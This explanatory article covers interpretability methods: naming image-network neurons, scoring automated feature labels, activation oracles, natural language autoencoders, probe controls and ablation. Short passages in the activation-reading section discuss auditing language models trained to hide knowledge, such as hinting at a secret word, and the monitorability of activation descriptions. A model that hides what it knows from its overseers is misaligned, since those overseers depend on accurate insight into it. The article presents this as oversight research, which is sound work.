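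The naming method is called concept induction. A program receives P, N and a knowledge base K, which here consists of the object lists and the Wikipedia hierarchy. It searches for a class expression E that satisfies

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(n) for every n in N,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Suppose the list for one photograph includes a crosswalk, and the hierarchy classifies crosswalks as road markings. Then K implies that the photograph shows a road marking, although nobody wrote this down, and "road marking" becomes a possible name. An expression can also join two classes. Neuron 49 received "footboard, chain", which fits only photographs that show both. A perfect expression often doesn't exist, so the program, ECII, ranks approximate ones. It also takes shortcuts, because an exact search through two million classes would be too slow.

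The condition for N requires only that K does not imply E(n). So if a photograph shows a crosswalk but its object list leaves it out, the photograph counts as having no crosswalk. Such gaps are common enough to matter. For a later test, Dalal and colleagues paid people to add missing objects to the lists of 1,050 photographs.

### Why a near-perfect fit means little

ECII ranked the expressions by coverage:

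coverage(E) = (|{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}|) / |P ∪ N|

The numerator counts the positives that fit the label and the negatives that don't, so coverage is ordinary classification accuracy. Accuracy is misleading when negatives greatly outnumber positives, as they usually do for a selective neuron. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, a label that fits no photograph scores (0 + 90)/100 = 0.90. A label that fits 8 of the positives and 12 of the negatives scores only (8 + 78)/100 = 0.86, although it is clearly more informative. IoU, computed over photographs instead of pixels, ranks the two correctly, with 0 for the first label and 8/(10 + 20 − 8) = 0.36 for the second.

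Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures by corrupting correct labels in two ways. One test removes a random half of the marks showing where the concept is present, and the other adds false marks. A good measure should fall in both tests. Suppose a neuron activates on exactly the 1% of inputs that contain its concept. Removing half the marks lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.995, but lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy failed the tests, and only five measures passed both, including IoU, correlation and the F1 score (an average of precision and recall).

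All 50 labels that ECII found had a coverage of at least 0.96. Only 20 passed the test on new pictures from the web, which required at least 80% of the pictures found for a label to activate the neuron. Coverage averaged 0.993 for these 20 labels and 0.992 for the other 30, so it was almost useless for predicting which labels would pass.

The table shows four neurons. The last column assumes that one picture in ten shows the labelled concept.

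| Neuron and label | Coverage | Label's own pictures that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "cross_walk" | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | 25% |
| 41, "open_fireplace, coffee_table" | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% | 38% |
| 43, "central_reservation" | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 11% |
| 60, "paper_towels, jar" | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Neuron 60 has the highest coverage of the four, but none of the 87 pictures of paper towels and jars activated it. Hardly any other web pictures did either, so the test rules out the name without providing a better one. Neuron 43, by contrast, easily passes the 80% rule, but it also activates on most pictures that don't show a central reservation, the strip between the two sides of a highway.

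Two quantities are needed to catch both failures. Recall is the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron, and precision is the share of activating pictures that show the concept. If t is the activation rate on the concept's own pictures, f the rate on other pictures and π the share of all pictures that show the concept, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

For neuron 43 with π = 0.1, this is 0.0955/(0.0955 + 0.765), or 11%, barely better than labelling pictures at random. Definitions differ between studies, and Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, whereas Dalal and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the label.

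### Error margins

These figures count any activation above zero. One caption in the article gives a threshold of 80% of the peak, but the same percentages appear later as rates above zero. Stricter thresholds exclude many false activations. With a threshold of 40% of its peak, neuron 43 activates on 19.7% of other pictures instead of 85.0%. However, the article gives the activation rate on the label's own pictures only for the zero threshold, so we can't calculate how much precision improves or recall falls.

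Dalal and colleagues give each label an "error margin", the percentage of other pictures that activate the neuron above a chosen threshold. Their tutorial, *Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, defines the same term as the gap between the two activation rates. Neuron 1's error margin is about 29% by the first definition, where smaller is better, and about 60 percentage points by the second, where larger is better.

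Under the first definition, the error margin is a false positive rate, and turning it into the probability that a detection is wrong requires knowing how common the concept is. Neuron 62, labelled "buffet", activates above 20% of its peak on 12.4% of pictures without a buffet. Dalal and colleagues wrongly conclude that detecting a buffet this way is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. If 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and all 10 activate the neuron, so do about 123 of the other 990, and 92% of the detections are wrong.

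Error margins also change with the data. Dalal and colleagues measured them on web pictures and checked them on the 1,050 ADE20K photographs with the improved object lists. At the zero threshold, most were lower on the photographs, but at higher thresholds the results were mixed. The crosswalk neuron exceeded 40% of its peak activation on 1.5% of other web pictures but on 9.8% of other ADE20K photographs. At the 60% threshold, Dalal and colleagues count 23 concepts as statistically confirmed, but 11 of them had higher error rates on the photographs than on the web pictures. Anyone relying on an error margin should measure it on the kind of input the network will receive.

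Requiring several neurons to activate together improves precision. Neuron 22 activates on 99.4% of skyscraper pictures and 54.9% of others. Neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 activate together on 80.6% of skyscraper pictures and 13.1% of others. If one picture in ten shows a skyscraper, precision rises from 17% to 41%. This is consistent with the network spreading "skyscraper" over several neurons, in which case a name for any one of them would describe only part of the pattern.

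### The same neurons named by CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4

CLIP-Dissect needs no object lists. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words as vectors in one shared space, so that a picture lies near the words that describe it. Dalal and colleagues gave it the 20,000 most common English words. For each neuron, the method looks for a word that fits the strongly activating photographs better than it fits photographs in general:

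score(w) = log p(w | strongly activating photographs) − λ log p(w)

Here p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word w, and λ sets how heavily common words are penalised. Suppose "room" has a probability of 0.30 on the activating photographs and 0.25 overall, while "sink" has 0.20 and 0.02. With λ = 1, "room" scores 0.18 and "sink" scores 2.3, so "sink" ranks higher although "room" fits the activating photographs better.

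Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the photographs, not the photographs themselves. They included the lists for all the positive photographs but for only one negative photograph per scene type, because the full negative set was too long for the prompt. They asked for the top three objects or general scenarios that set the positives apart, and tested one answer per neuron.

| Method | What it needs | Possible names | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different confirmed labels | Mean accuracy of linear probes |
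|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | Object lists and an ontology | About 2 million classes | 20 | 19 | 91.5% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Photographs and a word list | 20,000 words | 8 | 5 | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | Object lists | Any phrase | 27 | 14 | 87.6% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best. It produced the largest number of distinct confirmed labels, but GPT-4 named more neurons. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "Bathroom", "Kitchen" and "Living Room", restate the scene types the network was trained to tell apart. A broad name passes the 80% rule more easily but is less informative about what the neuron adds. Concept induction found more specific names. It labelled neuron 16 "mountain, bushes", although none of the ten scene types is a mountain, and 87.0% of the matching pictures activated the neuron. GPT-4 named the same neuron "Urban Landscape", and only 73.9%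 of the pictures matching that name activated it.

For neuron 1, CLIP-Dissect returned "restaurants", which is clearly wrong because restaurant pictures activated the neuron slightly less often than other pictures did. GPT-4 returned "Street Scene", and the neuron activated for 92.1% of the pictures with that label and 29.9% of the others. These rates are almost the same as those for "cross_walk", and both labels count as confirmed. The test can't distinguish between them because pictures of crosswalks nearly always show streets. Testing pictures of streets without crosswalks would help show which label fits better.

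The rates on "other" pictures are not comparable between methods either. Both CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 named neuron 49 "bedroom", but the rate on other pictures was 55.9% in one evaluation and 36.1% in the other, because each evaluation used the pictures collected for that method's other labels. A fair comparison would test every proposed name against one common set of pictures.

The probe accuracies measure how well a linear probe can read the named concepts from all 64 neurons in the layer together, so a concept can score well even if it is the wrong name for the neuron that prompted it. Dalal and colleagues note that the average for concept induction rises to 96.0% if they count only its 22 best concepts, to match the number of concepts from CLIP-Dissect. But choosing the best results after seeing the scores would raise any method's average.

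### Human ratings and auditable names

People preferred GPT-4's descriptions to those ECII drew from the ontology. In a separate experiment by the same group, a person, GPT-4 and ECII each listed seven concepts that distinguished one group of photographs from another, for 45 pairs of scene types such as "bakery" and "apartment building". Dalal and colleagues showed participants two lists at a time and asked them to choose the more accurate one. The 265 participants who remained after inattentive ones were excluded chose the human list over ECII's 83% of the time and over GPT-4's 69% of the time. They chose GPT-4's list over ECII's 63% of the time.

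ECII's lists still won in 12 of the 45 pairs, including hotel rooms and cockpits, by 79 votes to 11. For the bakery, ECII named only objects in the photographs, while GPT-4 also identified the kind of place. For a beauty salon, GPT-4 included "Public Transport", perhaps because the object lists contained words such as "tram" and "streetcar" next to "swivel chair".

The ratings show which method describes the difference between two groups of photographs in a way that people find accurate. They don't show which method names neurons better, because the experiment involved no neurons. Being able to describe such differences is useful for naming, but a description that sounds natural can still be wrong about the neuron. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current models might do better.

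The main advantage of concept induction is that a reviewer can check how it arrived at a name. For any label, they can list the positive photographs it misses and the negative ones it wrongly includes, then trace each case to an entry in an object list or a link in the hierarchy. They can also inspect the runners-up. For neuron 1, "cross_walk" had a coverage of 0.994 and "bushes, bush" had 0.993, which is too close to treat the first answer as settled. With GPT-4, a reviewer can read the prompt and the answer but can't follow the steps between them. CLIP-Dissect gives a score for every word, but the scores come from another trained network.

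An auditable method can still be wrong. The name for neuron 60 is as traceable as the one for neuron 1, but it failed completely. An audit lets researchers find out whether the cause was a missing object, a poor link in the hierarchy or the scoring rule, and correct it. An ontology also lets them control the vocabulary. For a medical network, they could include terms such as "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which a list of common English words would lack. However, somebody has to list what each input contains. Where such lists exist, it makes sense to collect candidate names from both an ontology and a language model, and to test them all on the same new pictures.

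### Automated labels for language-model features

A language model may have hundreds of thousands of neurons and features, too many for people to label. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the labelling in three steps. First, one language model reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. Second, another model reads only the explanation and predicts the activation on each token of other texts. Third, the procedure scores the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For example, if the true values on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 0 and the predictions are 0, 1, 4 and 0, the score is 0.97. Others soon applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

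Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so later pipelines added simpler tests. In detection, the scoring model receives an explanation and a passage and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the pipeline marks some tokens, and the model predicts whether those tokens match the explanation.

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a current method for describing features with a language model. The method sorts documents into bands by how strongly they activate a feature, with a separate band for documents that don't activate it. A small Gemini model receives ten documents from across the bands, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description of at most 20 words. The same model then reads the description and 50 documents and predicts each document's band. The description's score is the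 rank correlation between predicted and true bands. Including weak and inactive examples improves on showing only the strongest, which can make a broad feature look narrow.

Automatic labels still need checking against the texts. In one example from *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), the label looked partly wrong when compared with the texts that activated the feature most strongly. The feature seemed to respond to verbs that take a body part as an argument. A label that scores well on one collection of text may also fail on another, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

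Scores can be as misleading as coverage. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. In passages where the feature was active, the software marked only tokens with at least 30% of the passage's highest activation. It set the number of marks in the other passages by counting every active token, including weak ones. As a result, passages without the feature had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in passages with it.

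A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the negative passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9% on features from GPT-2 Small, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the explanations. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, so guessing gives 50%.) On 500 new features, a similar rule that was not given the mark count reached 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

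The tests that predict activations had a comparable flaw. The software had cut the stored passages around the token with the strongest activation, so that token was in the middle of 91.3% of the passages that activated a feature. Always predicting "active in the middle, inactive elsewhere" gave an average correlation of 0.73 with the true activations. When Chen cut passages at random positions, a scoring model reached a correlation of 0.33 when given the real explanations and 0.01 when given explanations shuffled between features. So the explanations contained some information, but much less than the original scores suggested.

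Chen found that one can learn little about an explanation from the level of its score, but did not find that published rankings of features or dictionaries were wrong. For image networks too, anyone reporting a score for a label should report what the best rule that ignores the label scores on the same examples, and what a shuffled label scores. For coverage, the first baseline would have been 0.90, the score of the label that fits nothing.

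Collecting examples for every feature is slow, and a newer approach avoids it. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations and trains the later layers to produce an explanation. The trained model can name features it was not trained on, including those of separately trained dictionaries. With a small adapter, it can also name features from other language models. This saves computation, but each explanation still has to pass a test on new texts.

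### Reading an activation out in words

A feature label describes what many inputs have in common, while other methods describe the activation vector that a language model produces at one point in one text. The simplest is Patchscopes, which uses the model to describe its own activation and needs no training. Lee, Song and colleagues explain the procedure in *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025). A researcher runs a text through the model and records the activation at the token of interest. The researcher then writes a prompt that pairs several names with short descriptions, such as "Syria" with "Country in the Middle East", and ends with the placeholder "x", replaces the activation at "x" with the recorded one, and lets the model continue. If the recorded activation came from "Jane Austen", the model might continue with "English novelist". Different examples in the prompt can draw out other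 information, such as the relation between two names.

The weakness of Patchscopes is that nothing in the model's training prepared it to receive an activation in this way. LatentQA, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, deals with this by training a model on triples of an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the training to about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the activations. To insert an activation v, they add it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

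h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracles were tested on models with hidden knowledge. In one test, a model had been trained to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that did not contain the word and named it correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Most of the oracle's answers were still wrong, and its output doesn't indicate which ones. Across four tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind on three.

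Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence to such answers. When the possible answers can be listed in advance, having the oracle score each candidate directly separated right from wrong answers best and also raised accuracy. This confidence serves the purpose that error margins were meant to serve for neurons, and it has a similar limitation because it depends on the right answer being in the list.

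A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model believes that a user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible reply without using the activation. Natural language autoencoders remove the question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

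L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

where AR(z) is the reconstruction and E is the average over activations and texts. The method thus works like a sparse autoencoder with English sentences in place of the list of feature strengths, and no separate labelling step is needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

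The descriptions can reveal things that nobody thought to ask about. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training even as reconstruction improved. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than those about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for repeated themes. They also deleted one statement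 at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true statements worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single statement was true.

These checks cover only statements about the text, which a reader can compare with the original. Statements about what the model is "thinking" can't be checked this way. According to work summarised in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), existing benchmarks can be solved from the conversation alone, and descriptions often contain information from the describing model itself instead of the model being examined. A useful benchmark therefore has to test for information that is in the activations but not in the text, as the secret-word test does. A baseline that uses only the text serves the same purpose here as the mark-counting rule does for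 feature labels.

Newer work tries to reduce the errors. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains one model to turn an activation back into text, rewarding it for recovering both the gist and the details. A second model answers questions using only that text, so a reader can inspect what each answer is based on. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduces the number of false claims by giving the verbalizer activations from several layers and positions. It also introduces tests of whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a silent fabrication. Scores on all of these tests rose early in training, but some fell as training continued, so better reconstruction does not reliably mean better descriptions.

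## Checking that a pattern is real and that the network uses it

Suppose a probe for "crosswalk" classifies 90% of new pictures correctly. The network may have learned to represent crosswalks, but the probe may also have learned the task by itself, or the crosswalk pictures may differ from the others in some irrelevant way, such as brightness. Checks that need only new data or a second probe can rule out many such alternatives. These checks are easy to run, so they should come before experiments that change the network's activations.

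### Held-out data

The test examples must not be in the probe's training data, and related examples should all go in either the training set or the test set. If ten photographs show the same street and nine are in the training set, the probe can classify the tenth by recognising the street.

A second test set from another source is worth adding because held-out examples from the same collection share its quirks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The original test sentences were all in English, so they could not reveal that the feature detected an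 English phrase.

### Shuffled labels

The simplest check on the probe is to shuffle the labels among the examples, train a new probe and score it on held-out data. The new probe should do no better than guessing. If it does better, some examples are probably in both the training and held-out data, or the scoring is wrong.

This check misses memorisation that carries over to new examples. A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on can do well by recognising each word and recalling its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45 and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, but they still apply in new sentences. The measure is

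selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's gain of 0.1 points may come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), so accuracy and selectivity favour different layers.

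*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises these control tasks because they give a word like "love" the same label everywhere, even though it can be a noun or a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the network is untrained. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, so selectivity is safer for comparing probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

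A control works best when it preserves the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to success. Success rates varied with position, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. The control shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which left position as informative as before. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 AUC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

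### An untrained network

The next check is to repeat the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Random layers often preserve much of the information in their input, so a probe may still recover properties that are easy to compute from that input. If a crosswalk probe scores 90% on the trained network and 80% on the untrained one, training accounts for only 10 points.

Sparse autoencoders need a similar check. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that had some parameters frozen at random values. When a probe could use five features, the partly frozen ones scored only 3–8% lower. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the network's own concepts.

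### Baselines that use only a confound

A confound is a property that accompanies a concept in the data but isn't part of the concept. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to distinguish AI-written text from human text. A single feature reached an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes read only the last token. When researchers suspect a confound, they can train a model on the confound alone and compare its score with the probe's.

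McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, ran this comparison while studying whether language models represent parallels between passages. Rhetorical parallels are phrases with matching structure, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened" in a Latin text. An expert had marked such phrases in 80 sermons by Augustine. Given one phrase, a, the task was to rank other phrases, c, from the same sermon so that the marked parallels came first. The probe's input combined the activation vectors of the two phrases:

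φ(a, c) = [h_a; h_c; |h_a − h_c|; h_a ⊙ h_c]

The semicolons join the four parts into one list, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The last two parts let even a linear probe respond to similarity.

The main score was mean average precision (MAP). If the two correct phrases are at ranks 1 and 4, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the mean of the average precision over all the rankings.

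On Llama 3.2 1B, the linear probe reached a MAP of 0.91 and a small neural network reached 0.93. A baseline that used only the number of tokens between the phrases reached 0.9843. Giving the probe both the distance and the activations raised this only to 0.9845. Parallel phrases in these sermons are usually close together, while the incorrect candidates came from elsewhere in the same sermon.

The probe's score of 0.93 is therefore not good evidence that the model represents rhetorical structure. It isn't evidence against this either, because distance alone scores 0.98 on this test, leaving almost no room for other information to improve the result. A better test would choose incorrect candidates at the same distances as the correct ones. Distance alone would then be no better than guessing, so any success by the probe would need another explanation.

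### Comparing a probe with a prompt

McGovern and colleagues also prompted models to score each candidate from 0 to 10. They repeated the whole comparison with short stories, where the correct candidates illustrated the same proverb as the first story. In one example, the first story is about a new chief executive who regrets bidding for a startup, the correct candidate is about a cook who burned the turkey, and a misleading candidate is about another new chief executive. This is close to analogy in Gentner's sense, because the correct story shares relations but few attributes with the first.

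| MAP | Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | Prompted Llama 3 models (1B and 8B) | Prompted GPT-5.2 | Prompted Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetorical parallels | 0.93 | 0.17–0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Parallels between stories | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models encode rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted. This follows only if the probes and prompts were tested on the same candidates, which the paper does not show. The prompts listed 20 candidates in random order, with 50 tokens of context, and started only from the first phrase of each parallel set. The probes started from every phrase and used activations computed from the whole sermon. The paper does not give the size of the probes' candidate pool, and for the stories it leaves the numbers as "X" and "Y".

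The random order was meant to remove clues about location from the prompt. But the probe's activations may still have contained such clues, and distance alone was enough for a score of 0.98. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 may therefore reflect a difference between the tests rather than knowledge that the model fails to express.

The small models may also have been guessing. For n candidates in random order, m of them correct, the expected average precision is

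E[AP] = (1/n) · [Hₙ + (m − 1)(n − Hₙ)/(n − 1)], where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

With 20 candidates, this gives 0.18 for one correct answer and 0.35 for five, which are almost exactly the scores of the prompted Llama models. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, these models ranked the correct one higher 45–49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the stories, the agreement between probe and prompt at 0.35 could mean that both failed, but we can't tell without knowing how many candidates the probe had and how many were correct.

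The results for the two larger models are more convincing. These models found most of the parallels among shuffled candidates, so the text contains enough information to find them without using distance. To test whether Llama's activations also contain this information, researchers would need to use the same candidates and context for the probe and the prompt, and report the score for a random order. The prompt should also include some solved examples, since the probe learned from labelled pairs.

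### Removing a pattern

Even a probe that passes all these checks shows only that information is present. The most common intervention for testing whether the network uses it is ablation, which removes something from the activations and measures the damage. For a neuron, researchers set the activation to zero, or to its average if zero would be an unusual value. For a direction ŵ of length 1, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

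h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that information often survives the ablation of what a probe reads. We therefore cannot safely conclude from a drop in performance, or the lack of one, whether the network uses that information. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. Performance collapses if the later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second.

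Jiang tested this on small models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After one direction was removed, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Training a new probe on the ablated activations is therefore a necessary check on any ablation of this kind.

A stronger method removes the probe's direction, trains another probe, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe beats guessing or a fixed limit is reached. The researcher then deletes all these directions in the running model and compares the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. Jiang measures damage as

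relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy of guessing).

If accuracy falls from 98% to 60% where guessing gives 50%, the relative drop is 38/48, or 79%. On the odd-or-even and permutation tasks, removing a single direction caused a relative drop of at most 4.9%, which made the information look unimportant. Removing the whole set of directions caused drops of 78–98% in nine of the ten combinations of model and task, compared with at most 3.9% for random directions. In one unusual run, no linear probe could read the value after 23 directions were removed, but the model solved the task as well as before, which is good evidence that the information was readable but not needed at that layer.

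The comparison with random directions matters because large deletions do harm whichever directions are removed. On the bracket task, deleting 100 of the transformer's 128 dimensions at random caused a relative drop of 59%. Deleting 32 directions caused a drop of 83% when they were the probe's directions, but only 4% when they were random.

Removing a probe's direction may leave the information in a nonlinear form, and the damage does not show where the network does the computation. For the bracket task in the language model Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

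### Adding, replacing and blocking information

Steering adds a direction v to the activations with a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

If this makes an image-captioning model mention crosswalks, the direction can affect the output. But it may play no part when the model processes ordinary inputs, because a large α can produce activations that no real picture would. Researchers should therefore try strengths within the normal range and compare the results with those from random directions of the same length. Jiang also cites Makelov and colleagues, who found in 2024 that an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

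Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. For example, a researcher records an activation while the model reads "Tokyo is in the country of" and inserts it at the same point while the model reads "Paris is in the country of". The effect is

recovery = (patched − original) / (source − original),

where each term measures how strongly the model prefers "Japan" to "France". If the preference is −4 for the Paris sentence, 6 for the Tokyo sentence and 4 after patching, recovery is 8/10, or 80%. The activation is then enough to carry most of the difference between these two inputs. Because patching copies the whole vector, it does not show which part of it mattered. Nor does it show that the model needs this activation, since other activations may carry the same information. At one layer of Mamba-130M, Jiang recovered 97.5% of the gap on the odd-or-even task by patching,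 although removing any single direction there cost almost nothing. Researchers also use patching to trace how models complete word analogies.

A researcher can learn which part of the vector matters by replacing only some features. One test in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) copies selected feature values from Tokyo to Paris. The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen attribute and its success at leaving the others unchanged. A supervised method that learned its own directions scored 0.87. Chanin's later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), measured 0.71 for a widely used autoencoder.

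Attention knockout tests the route that information takes between tokens. In a transformer, each token gathers information from earlier ones in proportion to attention weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σₖ exp(s_ik)

Here s_ij is the score from token i to token j. Setting this score to minus infinity makes the weight zero and blocks the connection. If the weights from the last word of a sentence to three earlier words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, blocking the first connection raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. If blocking the connection from the last word to "Paris" in the middle layers makes "France" less likely, the prediction depends on that connection.

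If the knockout changes nothing, the information may have moved in an earlier layer or through a word in between, such as "country". A change can also occur because the remaining words receive extra weight, so it helps to compare the result with that of blocking an irrelevant word of similar weight. Knockout identifies the route but not the information that moves along it, so researchers often combine it with probes or patching.

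### Whether sparse features beat simpler methods

Features can pass such checks and still be less useful than a probe or a prompt. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues evaluated more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. The autoencoders' features detected concepts better than the same number of residual stream coordinates, but simpler methods beat the autoencoders on several tasks. Designs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other tasks.

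Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder probes have a practical advantage on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they picked whichever of five ordinary probing methods scored best on validation data, so that the test results could not influence the choice, and reported its test score. They then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the options. Autoencoder probes scored best on validation data for 14 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered average test performance. The probes brought no meaningful gain when data were scarce or classes unbalanced, and did no better than logistic regression when labels were noisy. They often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

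An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a small advantage for autoencoders, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may be due to weak baselines. When both methods used only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens while the baselines still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine tokens.

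A second large evaluation had similar results. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four methods, including logistic regression and prompting, detected them better than an autoencoder did, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*. Prompting and further training were also better than the autoencoder at making a model include a concept in its answers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders a lower priority in response to such findings.

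Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start with a known concept, while autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown ones. In one example, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines selected autoencoder features that predicted clicks and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and raters found them more helpful. An unreliable feature does less harm here, because researchers can label which headlines contain the proposed concept and test the hypothesis without the autoencoder.

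This is a good reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but it does not explain why they detect known concepts poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same weakness on artificial data built from known directions, so the problem is not limited to language models. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when there are more concepts than neurons. It recommends improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them.

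Sparse features have also outperformed the original activations in some comparisons. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found them better for classifying unfamiliar kinds of images. The advantage disappeared without the sparsity penalty, which suggests that sparsity was responsible.

Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used features to match entries across ontologies, knowledge graphs and mathematical languages. They gave more weight to rare features:

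weight = max(0, log(N / (1 + n)))

Here N is the number of entries and n is the number that activate the feature. With 1,000 entries, a feature active on 999 of them gets a weight of 0, and one active on 9 gets 4.6. With Gemma 2 9B, this method beat the model's ordinary activations on all 12 tasks. The table shows scores for matching mathematical statements written for two proof assistants, Lean 4 and HOL Light. Each score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match.

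| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sparse features | 0.898 |
| Comparison of the text itself | 0.741 |
| Ordinary activations | 0.539 |
| Sparse features without weights | 0.493 |
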